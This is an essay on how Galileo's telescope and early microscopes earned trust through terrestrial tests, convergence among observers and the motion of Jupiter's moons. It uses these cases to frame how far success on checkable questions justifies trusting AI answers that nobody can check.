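# How early telescopes and microscopes came to be trusted, and what this implies for AI outputs that no one can check

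## The question an instrument raises when nothing else can see what it shows

Telescopes and microscopes came into scientific use in the seventeenth century and soon showed people things that nobody could see without them, such as moons around Jupiter and living creatures in a drop of water. People ordinarily find out whether an instrument works by comparing what it shows with something they already know, but they can't do this when it shows something for the first time.

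The best-known case is Galileo's discovery of Jupiter's four largest moons, which he announced in March 1610 in *Sidereus Nuncius* ("Sidereal Messenger"). He had found them with a telescope he made himself, and he warned that readers would not see them with one of less than twenty power. Even readers who distrusted telescopes therefore needed a strong one to check his report.

Some people did distrust the telescope, even for objects close at hand. *Empiricism Without the Senses* (Gal and Chen-Morris, 2010) quotes the Jesuit mathematician Orazio Grassi, who admired the instrument but recalled in 1619 that some had said it "carries spectres to the eyes and deludes the mind". The astronomer Johannes Kepler, by contrast, endorsed Galileo's report before he had seen a telescope. According to Gal and Chen-Morris, he took the instrument as a confirmation of his own optical theory. The theory gave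 him a reason to expect telescopes to work, but it could not confirm that the moons Galileo reported were real.

### Why an instrument's own readings cannot prove it reliable

Suppose a doubter had asked Galileo how he knew that his spyglass showed the truth about Jupiter, and he had answered that he had looked on dozens of nights and seen moons each time. His answer would assume that the spyglass was reliable, which is what the doubter questioned. Philosophers discuss this mistake using an example that Jonathan Vogel introduced in 2000 and that Briesen sets out in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*. A driver, Roxanne, has no reason to think her fuel gauge either reliable or unreliable. She sees the needle at "F", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge and the tank agreed. After doing this many times without recording a miss, she infers that the gauge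 is reliable. But a needle stuck at "F" would have produced the same record, because Roxanne never looked in the tank. The obvious remedy, which Briesen names, is to check the gauge against a dipstick.

The mistake is usually called epistemic circularity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* defines an epistemically circular argument as one that defends the reliability of a source with premises from that same source. It cites the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who compared this to asking a man whether he is honest, a question to which honest men and liars both answer yes.

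Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with this kind of circular argument. William Alston held that it can justify its conclusion if the source is in fact reliable, but he admitted that the same could be said for crystal-ball gazing, so the argument cannot separate good sources from bad. Vogel and others hold that it justifies nothing. The dispute hardly matters for the events of 1610, because Galileo had to persuade other people, and anyone who doubted the spyglass would also doubt every premise that relied on it.

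Alston also pointed out that nobody can test sense perception as a whole without using sense perception, so some circularity is unavoidable at that level. The telescope was easier to test because people already trusted their eyes at close range and could compare the telescope with them. Checking a gauge with a dipstick also requires someone to look at the dipstick, but this does not undermine the check, since looking at the dipstick does not depend on the gauge.

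### Checks, artifacts and agreement

An *independent check* is a way to find out whether a report is true without relying on the instrument or model that made it. An *artifact* is something in the output that comes from the instrument and not from the thing under study, such as the two kilograms a bathroom scale reads with nothing on it. Artifacts do little harm once people know about them, and can even be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes experimenters who could not purify certain organic substances and had to measure their infrared spectra in an oil paste. They expected the oil's spectrum to show up on top of the substance's, and when it did, they had more reason to trust the spectrometer.

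Now the owner puts dumbbells of five, ten and twenty kilograms on the scale and gets the right figures. The range from five to twenty kilograms is the *overlap region*, the cases in which people can compare what the new instrument shows with a source they already trust. Here that source is the number stamped on the dumbbell; for the telescope it was the naked eye at close range. Then a man of about ninety kilograms steps on. Trusting the scale's reading of his weight is a *transfer*, an inference from reliability in the overlap region to reliability beyond it. This inference is usually good, but it fails if the spring stiffens above fifty kilograms, which no number of trials with these dumbbells would reveal.

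Scientists constantly extend their trust in an instrument from cases they can check to cases they can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists strategies for experimenters who have only one type of apparatus, and the first is calibration. A new spectrometer, for example, should reproduce the Balmer series, a well-known set of lines in the light of hydrogen, before anyone relies on it for an unfamiliar substance. The article adds that neither calibration nor any combination of strategies guarantees a correct result.

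If a second scale also gives ninety kilograms, that is *convergence*, agreement between reports from different instruments, people or models. Its strength as evidence depends on how different the scales are. Two scales of the same make on the same thick carpet may both be wrong by the same amount. That would be a *shared error*, a fault common to several instruments that makes them agree on something false.

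The philosopher of science Ian Hacking described a model case of convergence in *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*. Electron microscopes show small dots in blood platelets. Hacking's mentor Richard Skaer suspected that the dots were artifacts and set out to prove it. He fixed slices of platelet to a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, so that he could find the same spot again, and took pictures first with an electron microscope and then with a fluorescence microscope. The dots appeared in the same places in both. Electron transmission and fluorescence have almost no physics in common, so it would have been "a preposterous coincidence" for both to produce the same artifact. Skaer gave up his suspicion within five minutes.

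Hacking thought this kind of reasoning could fail. On a hot day, people may look at a dark patch on a road from several directions, see it in the same place each time, and wrongly conclude that it is a puddle.

Nobody in 1610 could do what Skaer did, because every telescope then in use bent light through glass lenses. If several telescopes showed the same thing, that suggested it didn't come from one maker's bad glass or one observer's imagination, but it did not rule out a fault that all such telescopes shared.

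### How the early instruments worked

Galileo's telescope was a tube with a lens at each end. The lens at the front, the objective, was convex (thicker in the middle) and bent the light from a distant point inward toward a focus. Before the rays met, they passed through the eyepiece, a concave lens that straightened them out again. They now entered the eye at a steeper angle to the axis of the tube than they would have without the lenses, and so the object looked larger. It also stayed upright, which made the instrument convenient on land and at sea. Museo Galileo's *Telescope* gives the rule for its power:

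magnification = focal length of the objective ÷ focal length of the eyepiece

The focal length of a lens is the distance at which it brings parallel rays together or, for a concave lens, the distance from which they seem to spread. Museo Galileo's *Galileo's telescope* lists a surviving telescope that Galileo made, with focal lengths of 1,330 millimetres for the objective and 94 for the eyepiece. Dividing the first by the second gives a magnification of about 14. His best telescopes magnified more than 20 times. He wrote of one that brought things more than thirty times closer, but Albert Van Helden, in the notes to his translation of Galileo, finds no evidence that Galileo used it much.

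This design had a very narrow field of view. Light from objects off to the side left the eyepiece heading away from the eye, so the observer saw only a patch of sky about 15 arcminutes across. That is half the width of the full Moon, or a quarter of its area, as the American Physical Society notes. Galileo could therefore miss things if he pointed the telescope slightly off target. On 8 January 1610, his second night observing Jupiter, he saw only three moons because the fourth lay outside his field of view.

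The lenses added faults of their own. A lens bends blue light more than red, so the colours focus at different distances and bright objects get coloured fringes, a fault called chromatic aberration. Lens makers of the time also ground their lenses to a spherical curve, which focuses light from the edge of the lens at a different distance from light near the centre and blurs a point. Galileo reduced both faults by covering the outer part of the objective and leaving an opening of an inch or less, but this dimmed the image. Badly ground or badly aligned lenses could also show one star as two, and an observer who had seen this happen had fair reason to ask whether the specks beside Jupiter came from the glass as well.

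How fine a detail a telescope can show depends on its *resolving power*, which astronomers measure by the smallest angle at which it still shows two details as separate. Museo Galileo's *Analysing Early Observations* (2008) estimates that Galileo and several of his successors could resolve about 10 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), roughly the width of a one-euro coin at 450 metres. Below that limit, more magnification only makes a bigger blur. On the night of 7 January Galileo counted three bodies near Jupiter because two of the moons were so close together that he saw them as one.

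Microscopes came in two kinds. A single-lens microscope was a very strong magnifying glass, often a tiny bead, held close to the eye. Smaller beads magnified more. The Dutch microscopist Antoni van Leeuwenhoek used this kind and, by Hacking's account, made a separate lens for every specimen. A compound microscope, such as the one Robert Hooke used in London, had an objective that formed an enlarged image inside the tube and an eyepiece that enlarged this image again. It was more comfortable to use, but the eyepiece also enlarged the objective's blur and false colours. Given these faults, Hacking finds it amazing that anyone ever saw anything through a compound microscope, though he adds that a skilful technician can do wonders with awful equipment.

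### What people could and could not check in 1610

Observers had no independent check on Jupiter's moons, in the fairly narrow sense that no rival instrument or other method could show whether the four bodies were there. They did have partial checks, but only on objects that people already knew.

Galileo described a simple way to test a telescope's magnification. The observer draws two circles on paper, one with twenty times the diameter of the other, and fixes both to a wall. He looks at the small circle through the telescope with one eye and at the large circle with the other eye unaided. If the two look equal, the telescope magnifies twenty times. This is a *terrestrial test*, a trial of a telescope on objects on Earth that people can walk up to and inspect.

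Some of what Galileo saw through the telescope could also be checked without it. When he drew the Pleiades, a small cluster of stars, he gave a double outline to the six that people can see with the naked eye and a single outline to thirty-six new ones. Any reader could go outside and confirm the six. Late in February he began to measure Jupiter's position against a nearby star, and found that the planet moved just as predicted by astronomical tables compiled without a telescope.

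All of this evidence supported the telescope, but none of it showed that the moons were real. The wall test measures magnification, and a telescope that magnifies exactly twenty times could still show a false speck beside a bright light. The six Pleiades already known show that the telescope keeps real stars in their places, but not that it adds no false ones. To accept the moons on this evidence, a reader had to assume that the telescope was also reliable for things only it could show.

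The missing check was at least possible in principle. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, whose view Hacking discusses, points out that people could travel to Jupiter and look at its moons with their own eyes, but nobody can shrink to the size of a microbe to look at one. He concludes that people see through some telescopes but not through microscopes. Hacking replies that people can shrink a grid instead. Manufacturers draw a large lettered grid in ink, reduce it photographically and deposit metal on the result. Anyone who puts the tiny disc under a microscope sees the same letters that were drawn. The procedure extends the overlap region to a scale too small for the unaided eye, but Leeuwenhoek had nothing like it.

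### The question about AI models

AI models now give people some answers that can be checked independently and others that cannot. When a model writes a mathematical proof in a suitable formal language, a separate program can check every step, as the dipstick did, so people can accept the theorem without trusting the model. Many other questions have no such check. If someone asks a model what a policy will do over the next fifty years, or which side is right in a dispute that divides the experts, nobody has an answer to compare with the model's. People can still test the model on questions they have already settled, which make up its overlap region. They can also ask other models and look for convergence, although models that learned from much the same text may share errors. They need to know when success on the settled questions justifies believing the model on the open ones. The philosopher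 Philip Kitcher gave the name "Galilean strategy" to the argument that it often does, after Galileo, who had to rely on it. Later instruments have supplied the answers that users of early telescopes and microscopes lacked, so we can now see which transfers of trust were sound and which led careful observers into error.

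## Testing Galileo's telescope on Earth and the objection that the sky is different

In August 1609 Venetian officials tried two telescopes from the bell tower of St Mark's. One belonged to a foreign craftsman, who asked the Senate for a thousand ducats and let officials look through the instrument but not open it. *Replication or Monopoly* (Biagioli, 2001) explains that the Senate's adviser, Paolo Sarpi, opposed the purchase because of the price but didn't object to the secrecy. The other telescope was Galileo's, which magnified eight or nine times. The Senate gave him tenure at the University of Padua and a higher salary in return for it. The senators didn't need to know how either telescope worked because they could test it by looking through it.

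### Churches and ships

From the tower, people looked through Galileo's telescope at the church of Santa Giustina in Padua, more than thirty kilometres away, and watched others going in and out of a church on the island of Murano. Museo Galileo's *Astronomical discoveries and return to Florence (1609-1610)* quotes this account from Antonio Priuli, an amazed senator. On 24 August Galileo wrote to the Doge, the head of the Venetian state. In his draft, translated in Cabinet's *The uses of the telescope, 1609-10*, he promised that the telescope would reveal enemy ships two hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and that an observer could tell their number and kind.

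Some of these trials were stricter tests than others. Everyone on the tower knew Santa Giustina, so a viewer might recognise a blurred dome and fill in the rest from memory. Nobody knew beforehand who was going into the church on Murano, though someone could row across and ask. To check a sighting of ships, an observer only had to wait. He could write down three galleys and a merchantman, then count what sailed in two hours later. If the lenses had produced a false speck, a fault Galileo's wall test could not expose, he would have recorded a ship that never came.

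The simplest test on Earth used a distant building. As Magnus (2003) describes it in *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy*, Galileo could point the telescope at the building and let anyone see details otherwise visible only from closer up. A doubter could then walk over and check.

All these objects were large, people looked at them in daylight, and they already knew what churches and ships look like. By January 1610 Galileo was also using a different telescope, with other lenses and a power of about twenty, so the trials in Venice had not tested the one through which he saw Jupiter's moons. He could repeat them with the new telescope, and he said he had tested it a great deal. In May 1610 he complained to Matteo Carosio, a physician in Paris, about critics who claimed to know how the instrument deceived people although they had never seen it. He asked whether they thought him so senseless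 that he had tried it "a hundred thousand times on a hundred thousand stars and other objects" without noticing any deception.

The number is a figure of speech, since it would have taken more than three hundred trials a day. It also includes trials that differ greatly in their value as evidence. For stars too faint to see without a telescope, repeated trials couldn't show that the telescope was accurate, because Galileo had no other way to check what he saw. The trials on "other objects" could be much stronger evidence, but Galileo did not say how many he made.

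### Two nights in Bologna

Six weeks after his book came out, Galileo stopped in Bologna on his way home from Tuscany, where he had shown Jupiter's moons to the Grand Duke. He stayed with Giovanni Antonio Magini, the professor of mathematics, and on the nights of 24 and 25 April he tried to show the moons to more than twenty of the city's scholars. A month later Magini wrote to Kepler that Galileo had achieved nothing, because none of them had seen the moons perfectly.

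Magini's assistant, a young Bohemian named Martin Horky, was much harsher. He had tested the telescope himself and secretly made a cast of its front lens, probably while Galileo slept. On 27 April he wrote to Kepler that the telescope worked wonderfully on earthly objects but poorly in the sky, where it made fixed stars appear double. That summer he published a pamphlet against Galileo, the *Brevissima peregrinatio contra Nuncium Sidereum*.

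In that pamphlet Horky reported, as he had not in his April letter, that he had seen two tiny spots near Jupiter on the first night and all four on the second. Biagioli compared this with Galileo's log and found the same configurations on both nights. So Horky, who denied that the moons existed, had recorded them correctly. His testimony makes it very unlikely that Galileo imagined the spots. It does less to show that the telescope didn't produce them, because both men used the same one, and Galileo may have told his guests where to look.

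In June, Horky also confided to a correspondent his theory that the spots appeared as soon as the eye strayed from the point where the rays came together. If so, different people should have counted different numbers, depending on how they held their heads. But Horky and Galileo both counted two spots on one night and four on the next.

The doubled star was better evidence. By Horky's account, Galileo was among those who saw Spica, the brightest star in Virgo, as two stars on the second night. Spica is visible without a telescope as a single point of light, so comparing the two views showed that the telescope had produced an artifact. But when Horky wrote to Kepler again on 24 May, his complaint had changed. He now said that the telescope deceived both on Earth and in the sky, and that he could make a single candle at night look like several. If the telescope could do this to a candle, it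 did not double Spica because the sky is different.

Kepler replied that he too saw double through such instruments. He suspected that people's eyes differed, so that a telescope that worked for one person would not work for another, and he thought Galileo could silence most doubters by fitting each of them with a suitable concave lens. Such differences may explain part of what went wrong in Bologna, where more than twenty people took turns at one telescope.

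Magini's own position is less clear. He believed that the planets circled the Earth, resented Galileo's salary, and worked hard in private letters to damage his reputation. Museo Galileo's *Martin Horky* relates that when Horky published his pamphlet without permission, Magini threw him out of the house and told Galileo that he had had no part in it. Some of this was plainly self-protection. But his statement to Kepler that nobody had seen the planets *perfectly* was fair, and he did not say that nobody had seen anything. By June he was endorsing a Venetian merchant's report of the moons, although his own eyesight was too poor to see them. In October he asked Galileo for an eyepiece so that he could finish a telescope of his own.

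Biagioli thinks that Magini and Horky had reasonable grounds for doubt and that Galileo did little to remove them. Galileo had spent almost three weeks in Tuscany but stayed only two nights in Bologna. Horky believed that Galileo was dejected when he left on the morning of 26 April. Biagioli's explanation is that the Easter recess was over and Galileo had to teach in Padua.

Cesare Cremonini never looked at Jupiter's moons. He was a philosopher at Padua, a good friend of Galileo's and, according to History Today's *Galileo’s Telescopes*, the highest-paid academic in Italy. He reportedly feared that the telescope would give him a headache. Biagioli points out that a man who had built his career on Aristotle also had little to gain from looking. A quick look would not have told him much either, because early telescopes showed so many spurious objects that someone who spent only a few minutes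 at the eyepiece could fairly suspect the moons were spurious too. His refusal was therefore not a rejection of proof, and it shouldn't count as evidence for or against the telescope.

In a letter to Kepler of 19 August 1610, which the website Famous Trials prints in translation, Galileo wrote that many people in Pisa, Florence, Bologna, Venice and Padua had seen the new planets but were keeping silent. One man in Venice boasted that he had observed them several times and knew for certain that they were not planets, because they were always seen with Jupiter. He evidently trusted the telescope and disagreed with Galileo only about what it showed.

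### Four premises against the telescope

Horky's first complaint, that the telescope worked on Earth and failed in the sky, can be turned into a serious argument against the transfer from ships to stars. It needs four premises:

1. Aristotle's physics divided the universe at the Moon. Below it everything consisted of earth, water, air and fire. Above it everything consisted of a fifth substance, the aether, which never changed. Trials through a few miles of air therefore could not show what happened to light that had crossed the aether.
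2. Someone looking at a ship knows what ships look like and can judge its size from the water and the shore. Nobody had any such familiar cues for specks beside Jupiter.
3. The images had obvious faults, including coloured fringes and doubled stars.
4. Nobody had a theory of lenses and vision good enough to separate these faults from real objects. Kepler's *Dioptrice*, which explained how two lenses together form an image, came out only in 1611.

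The philosopher Paul Feyerabend made the best-known modern case of this kind in *Against Method* (1975). In his summary of the telescope chapter, he described the first telescopic observations of the sky as "indistinct, indeterminate, contradictory" and in conflict with what everyone could see with the naked eye. He added that the only theory that could have distinguished illusions from real phenomena, by which he meant Kepler's optics of 1604, had failed simple tests. In Kepler's theory, the eye places an object at the point from which the rays entering the eye seem to spread. If a magnifying glass is held over a page so that the print lies at its focus, the rays come out parallel. The print should then look infinitely far away, but it doesn't.

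Feyerabend thought Galileo was right to press on, and he used the case to argue that science advances when scientists break its supposed rules. He held that a new idea at this stage has to win support by "irrational means such as propaganda", because good arguments for it do not exist yet. If he was right, nobody in 1610 had good reason to trust the telescope on Jupiter just because it had proved reliable on ships.

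### What survives of the objection

Peter Machamer published a detailed reply to an early version of Feyerabend's argument in 1973. *Relativism, a Case Study*, a thesis chapter on Feyerabend's philosophy, describes the exchange. Machamer observed that people had applied the same optics to the heavens and the Earth since antiquity, for instance to judge the sizes and positions of heavenly bodies. He also pointed out that a telescope bends light on Earth, whatever the light has passed through before. Faults in the lenses should therefore spoil the view of a tower as well as a star.

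This reply deals with the glass but not with the aether in front of it. Kepler had refrained from building a telescope partly because he supposed that air and celestial matter would blur small details, and that magnification could not remove the blur. After reading Galileo, he concluded that the aether was so thin that a single piece of lens put more matter in the way than all the aether did. As an answer to a doubter this was circular, because he inferred the aether's thinness from what the telescope had shown. Later he found a better argument that did not depend on a telescope. The naked eye sees tiny stars across an enormous distance, undimmed and with their different colours, and this could not happen if the aether had any density or colour of its own.

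Other observations had also weakened the division between heaven and Earth. New stars had appeared in 1572 and 1604, and a comet in 1577. Astronomers, above all Tycho Brahe, looked for their parallax, the shift in a nearby object's position against the stars when people observe it from different places. They concluded that all three lay beyond the Moon, where nothing was supposed to change. Machamer concluded from this that the old distinction had collapsed by 1610. Feyerabend answered, surely correctly, that it "collapsed with some, it did not collapse with others".

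But someone who still believed in the distinction could not use it against the telescope alone. If light was distorted as it passed from the aether into the air, then naked-eye observations were distorted too, and the traditional tables of the planets rested on bad data. Feyerabend accepted this, saying that the astronomers who "boldly triangulated into space" had been negligent or muddled and had succeeded anyway. His answer is consistent, but it gives no reason to trust the telescope less than the eye, so the premise about the aether does not support the objection, even though many educated people believed it.

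Galileo lacked a full optical theory of his telescope, but this matters less than it seems to. He wrote that he had worked out the instrument "on the basis of the science of refraction" and promised readers a complete theory of it, but Biagioli finds no trace of such a work, even in manuscript. Machamer thought that Galileo knew enough optics to have reason to trust the telescope. Feyerabend replied that he had never denied Galileo a knowledge of "baby-optics", but that Galileo lacked an account of how the eye and brain respond to light that has passed through lenses.

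Nobody else could fully explain the telescope in 1610 either, yet according to Biagioli, most people had accepted Galileo's claims by the end of that year, before Kepler's book appeared. Kepler's failed rule concerned how far away an object looks, and a person can badly misjudge the distance of a speck while correctly seeing that it is there.

Some optical theory could also lead people who trusted the telescope to misread it. Orazio Grassi, the Jesuit who defended the telescope in 1619, explained how it worked using the traditional geometry of vision. Gal and Chen-Morris show that this led him to think a telescope enlarges things less the farther away they are, and hardly enlarges the fixed stars at all. The comet of 1618 also grew very little in the telescope, which he took as a sign that it lay beyond the Moon. Galileo replied that a telescope that makes a ball half a mile away look a thousand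 times larger will do the same for the Moon, Jupiter or a star. He was right about the lenses, and the stars' apparent failure to grow had another cause.

Gray's *galileo and the telescope* lists the lack of familiar cues among the things that make a telescope hard to use, along with the tiny field of view, the shaking and the need to focus. For the Moon, Galileo relied on cues from Earth. He saw bright points in the dark part of the Moon, well away from the lit part, and over two or three hours they grew and joined the lit part. He reminded his readers that on Earth the rising Sun lights the mountain tops before it reaches the plain. He also noticed that the smaller spots always had their dark side towards the Sun, as valleys do in the early morning. A doubter could reject the comparison with mountains because it assumed that the Moon was like the Earth. It was harder to blame the lens,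 since the effects of a flaw in the glass would not depend on the position of the Sun.

Some things in the sky were also familiar. Everybody knew the Moon's large dark patches, and the telescope showed them too. Magnus discusses a subtler comparison, from Kitcher's reconstruction of Galileo's reasoning, which uses details that only people with very sharp eyes can see unaided but everyone can see through a telescope. Galileo remarked that the seventh star of the Pleiades "almost never appears". If someone who can normally see only six stars sees a seventh through the telescope, and a sharp-eyed friend then picks out the same star unaided, the friend has confirmed what the telescope showed, just as the ship's arrival in port two hours later does. Galileo's book does not describe anyone carrying out this trial, however, and one star is a small sample compared with all the new ones he drew in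 the same cluster.

The strongest part of the objection concerns the faults in the images. *Relativism, a Case Study*, which is mostly critical of Feyerabend, grants that Galileo could not separate real objects from artifacts with certainty because he could not inspect the heavens up close. It concludes that the doubters were neither stupid nor merely dogmatic, but that Feyerabend had not shown Galileo's supporters to be irrational.

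Magnus argues that extending trust to cases nobody can check requires a positive reason, not just the absence of a reason for doubt. For a telescope, he suggests the obvious reason that it is the same object, made of the same glass, whether it points at a building or at Jupiter. This is a good reason if the glass works equally well for both kinds of object, but the terrestrial tests did not establish that. A ship in daylight is a large object of moderate brightness. Jupiter's moons are points of light beside a much brighter body on a black background, and a lens that shows a ship clearly may surround a bright point with flare or split it in two. This problem had little to do with Aristotle's boundary at the Moon. A better terrestrial test would have used a lantern on a dark night, with smaller lamps beside it at measured distances. An observer a mile away could have counted the lamps through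 the telescope, then walked over to check. The closest Horky came to such a test was with a candle, and the telescope failed it.

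## Jupiter's moons and the observers who confirmed them, 1610 to 1612

A telescope that made one candle look like several could also have put false specks of light beside Jupiter. Galileo's best evidence that the specks were real was that they moved. He noted their positions from 7 January 1610 onward, and the final draft of those notes is in the National Central Library in Florence, according to Live Science's *Document supposedly written by Galileo is a fake*. The fake is a sheet at the University of Michigan that scholars long took for his working notes. Bentley Historical Library's *Discovering a Forgery* describes how the historian Nick Wilding exposed it as a twentieth-century forgery.

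### The log of 7 to 15 January 1610

The four moons are now called Io, Europa, Ganymede and Callisto, in order of distance from Jupiter. Galileo could not tell them apart at first, and on most nights he saw fewer than four. The right-hand column of the table gives the reasons, mostly from Van Helden's notes to Galilei. Galileo counted the hours from sunset.

| Night | What Galileo recorded | What he missed |
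|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Two specks east of Jupiter, one west | Io and Europa looked like one speck |
| 8 January | Three specks, all west | Callisto, far to the east, was outside his field of view |
| 9 January | Cloud | |
| 10 January | Two specks, both east | Io was lost in Jupiter's glare; Europa and Ganymede looked like one speck |
| 11 January | Two specks, both east | Io and Europa were too close to Jupiter |
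| 12 January | One speck on each side; by the third hour another, almost touching Jupiter on the east | Io and Callisto were too close to Jupiter at first |
| 13 January | One speck east, three west | Nothing |
| 14 January | Cloud | |
| 15 January | Four specks, all west; by the seventh hour only three | One moon, at the later hour |

On the first night Galileo took the specks for fixed stars, though he noticed that they were brighter than other stars of their size and lay in a straight line parallel to the ecliptic, the Sun's yearly path through the stars. His earlier telescopes had not shown them, and he thought this was because those telescopes were too weak. A doubter could equally have said that the specks came from a flaw in the new telescope's lenses.

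On 8 January all three specks were west of Jupiter. If they were fixed stars, Jupiter must have moved east past them overnight, but according to the astronomical tables it was moving west. Galileo suspected that the tables were wrong. Two nights later the specks he could see were east of Jupiter, so the planet would have had to move back past them, and he knew that Jupiter could not move like that. He also found no other stars near Jupiter along the zodiac that he might have mistaken for the specks. He concluded that the specks themselves were moving.

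On 11 January the outer speck looked about twice as large as the inner one, though they had looked about equal the night before. Galileo decided, "entirely beyond doubt", that three bodies were circling Jupiter as Venus and Mercury circle the Sun. They were circling Jupiter, but he had missed a fourth moon, which he first saw on 13 January after he had secured his telescope more firmly.

Galileo was wrong to assume that the three specks he saw on 8 January were the same three he had seen the night before. Longhin (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of Galilei's observations of Jupiter satellites*, compared all 64 printed sketches with the positions a modern sky simulator gives for the same hours. Between the two nights, Callisto had dropped out of Galileo's view, Io had crossed from east to west, and Europa had become visible on its own. The sketches generally match the simulator well. On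 these first nights Galileo's telescope failed to show some moons and merged others, but it did not show any that weren't there. He made few mistakes later in the log. On 12 February, while travelling from Venice back to Padua, he seems to have drawn one moon on the wrong side of the planet.

### Why a fault in the lens would not move like a moon

Biagioli argues that the evidence for the moons was what he calls the "movie" of their motions, rather than any single view, which showed at best a few bright dots. Galileo recorded more than sixty configurations over forty-four nights, and they fill about 40 per cent of his book. He kept observing until 2 March, although he was already certain on 11 January and feared that somebody else would publish first.

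The motion has a simple form. From the Earth we see the moons' orbits almost edge-on, so a moon that travels in a circle seems to slide back and forth along a line through Jupiter. Its distance east or west of the planet at time *t* is

*x* = *A* sin(2π*t*/*T* + *φ*)

where *A* is the radius of the orbit, *T* is the time the moon takes to go round once, and *φ* depends on where it was at the start. The moon appears to move slowly at the far ends of the line and fastest when it passes Jupiter. Longhin remarks that Galileo could have found this change of speed in his own data, but did not.

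A bubble in the glass or a badly aligned lens might put a false speck beside Jupiter, but the speck would stay in the same place as long as the lenses did. It would turn if the observer turned the tube, and it ought to appear beside other bright planets as well. Luca Valerio, a mathematician in Rome, made part of this argument in May 1611. He wrote that the same glass, aimed in the same way at the same planet, could not show three stars to the west one evening and a very different arrangement on others, because an unchanging cause does not produce changing effects. That month Galileo jokingly promised 10,000 scudi to anyone who could build a telescope that showed moons around one planet but not around the others.

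Some of the best evidence came from single nights. In Galilei's account, he could not tell at the second hour of 19 January whether a small star was almost touching Jupiter on the east. By the fifth hour he saw it clearly, halfway between Jupiter and the next star, and an hour later it was almost as bright as the others. He had written down his doubt before the moon moved far enough out of Jupiter's glare for him to be sure.

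The book did not prove that each moon kept a regular timetable. Galileo gave no periods in it and asked other astronomers to find them. Longhin tested whether they could have done so from Galileo's sketches by running a modern search for repeating patterns on all the positions together, without identifying the moons. The search found the four true periods, but also a false one of about 2.3 days that stood out about as strongly. Once Longhin had used the simulator to sort the specks by moon, the same sketches gave all four periods with statistical uncertainties of 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. The drawings therefore did contain the regularity, but a reader in March 1610 could see only that the specks moved quickly and kept close to one line. That made a fault in the lens unlikely, but a reader could still suspect Galileo of making the drawings up.

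### Confirmations by other observers

By the end of 1610, at least five observers or groups had seen Jupiter's moons without Galileo present. Biagioli gives the dates and instruments.

| Observer | When | Telescope | Direct help from Galileo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonio Santini, Venice | May; again in September | His own | None, though he had probably observed with Galileo |
| Johannes Kepler, Prague | 30 August to 9 September | Made by Galileo and borrowed from the Elector of Cologne | The telescope, which Galileo had not meant for him |
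| Thomas Harriot, England | October | Not one of Galileo's | None |
| Nicolas Peiresc and Joseph Gaultier, France | November | Not one of Galileo's | None |
| Jesuits of the Roman College | From 22 November | Santini's and their own | None, except advice to use a sturdy mount |

Santini was the Venetian merchant whose report Magini had endorsed in June. He had no particular background in astronomy or optics, but within two months of the book's publication he had built a telescope strong enough to show the moons. From late May until late July Jupiter was too close to the Sun to observe. On 20 September Santini found all four moons east of the planet, and three days later one was on its left and three were on its right. In October he told Galileo that he had seen them several times in different positions and no longer had any doubt.

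Kepler's confirmation depended more on Galileo, because he used one of Galileo's telescopes. Kepler had each observer draw in chalk what he had seen, out of sight of the others, before they compared drawings. Agreement between separate drawings is hard to blame on imagination or prompting. Nobody is known to have taken this precaution at the failed viewing in Bologna. To rule out a fault in the telescope, Kepler had to rely on the changes in the moons' positions from night to night, which he published in a short book, the *Narratio*. Before he had a good telescope, he had already noticed that Horky's report from Bologna matched the positions Galileo had sent him.

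The Jesuits at the Roman College, their order's university, were the most authoritative and careful observers. Their senior mathematician, Christoph Clavius, doubted the moons at first. One of his students, Paolo Lembo, had been building telescopes since the summer without any outside example, and these eventually showed the moons when the sky was very clear. Santini sent two more telescopes. The Jesuits saw the specks on four nights between 22 and 27 November, and Clavius wrote to Santini that they were still not sure whether these were planets. From 28 November they recorded the positions daily. On 17 December Clavius sent Galileo diagrams and wrote that the bodies were plainly "not fixed stars, but errant ones", since they changed their positions relative to Jupiter.

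The order of events supports Biagioli's point about motion. The Jesuits could see the specks in November, but they were convinced only after watching them move for more than two weeks. They also had no theoretical reason to want the moons to exist, since they did not share Galileo and Kepler's belief that the Earth went round the Sun.

Harriot and the French observers played no part in persuading the public, but their reports add to the evidence we have now. Agreement among observers could not by itself rule out an error shared by all telescopes of the same design. The moons' motion was stronger evidence against such an error, because a flaw in the design would not have moved four specks back and forth at four different speeds.

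Another observer, Simon Marius, court astronomer at Ansbach in Germany, may have been completely independent. He said he began taking notes on the moons at the end of December 1609. Ansbach still used the older calendar, ten days behind Galileo's, so this was early January 1610 by his. But Astronomy's *Who really discovered Jupiter's four large moons?* dates Marius's first publication to 1611, in an almanac that few people saw, and his full account to 1614. Historians have disputed his claim ever since, and even if it is true, readers in 1610 did not know about it.

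### What the Jesuits would and would not certify

In April 1611, while Galileo was visiting Rome, Cardinal Robert Bellarmine asked the college's mathematicians whether Galileo's reported discoveries were well founded. Four of them, including Clavius and Lembo, replied within days. They agreed that four stars moved about Jupiter very quickly, sometimes all to the east, sometimes all to the west and sometimes on both sides, almost in a straight line. These could not be fixed stars, they reasoned, because their distances from Jupiter and from one another changed.

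The group disagreed about the Moon. None of them denied that it looked very uneven through the telescope, but Clavius thought it more probable that the surface was smooth and that some parts of the Moon were denser than others. Others thought the surface really was uneven but were not certain enough to affirm it.

Clavius accepted that the telescope showed the Moon's markings faithfully but rejected mountains as the explanation. His theory could account for permanent light and dark patches, but it had more trouble with the small spots and bright points that changed with the Sun's position.

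Biagioli suggests that Jupiter's moons were easier to accept than the mountains on our Moon because astronomers already knew that planets moved in regular periods. Once they had watched the specks near Jupiter for long enough, they could place them in the same category. They knew of no mountains in the sky, so Galileo had to explain what he saw on the Moon by comparing it to sunrise on Earth.

### Did it take special skill to see the moons?

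Historians have disagreed about how much the confirmations owed to the observers' abilities. Stillman Drake, a Galileo scholar and translator, thought the evidence was plain. He called the objections "so silly that it is hard for the modern mind" to take them seriously, and attributed the trouble that good astronomers had to a shortage of suitable telescopes. Yet his first English translation of Galileo's book left out the observations from 14 January to 25 February, which made up much of the evidence.

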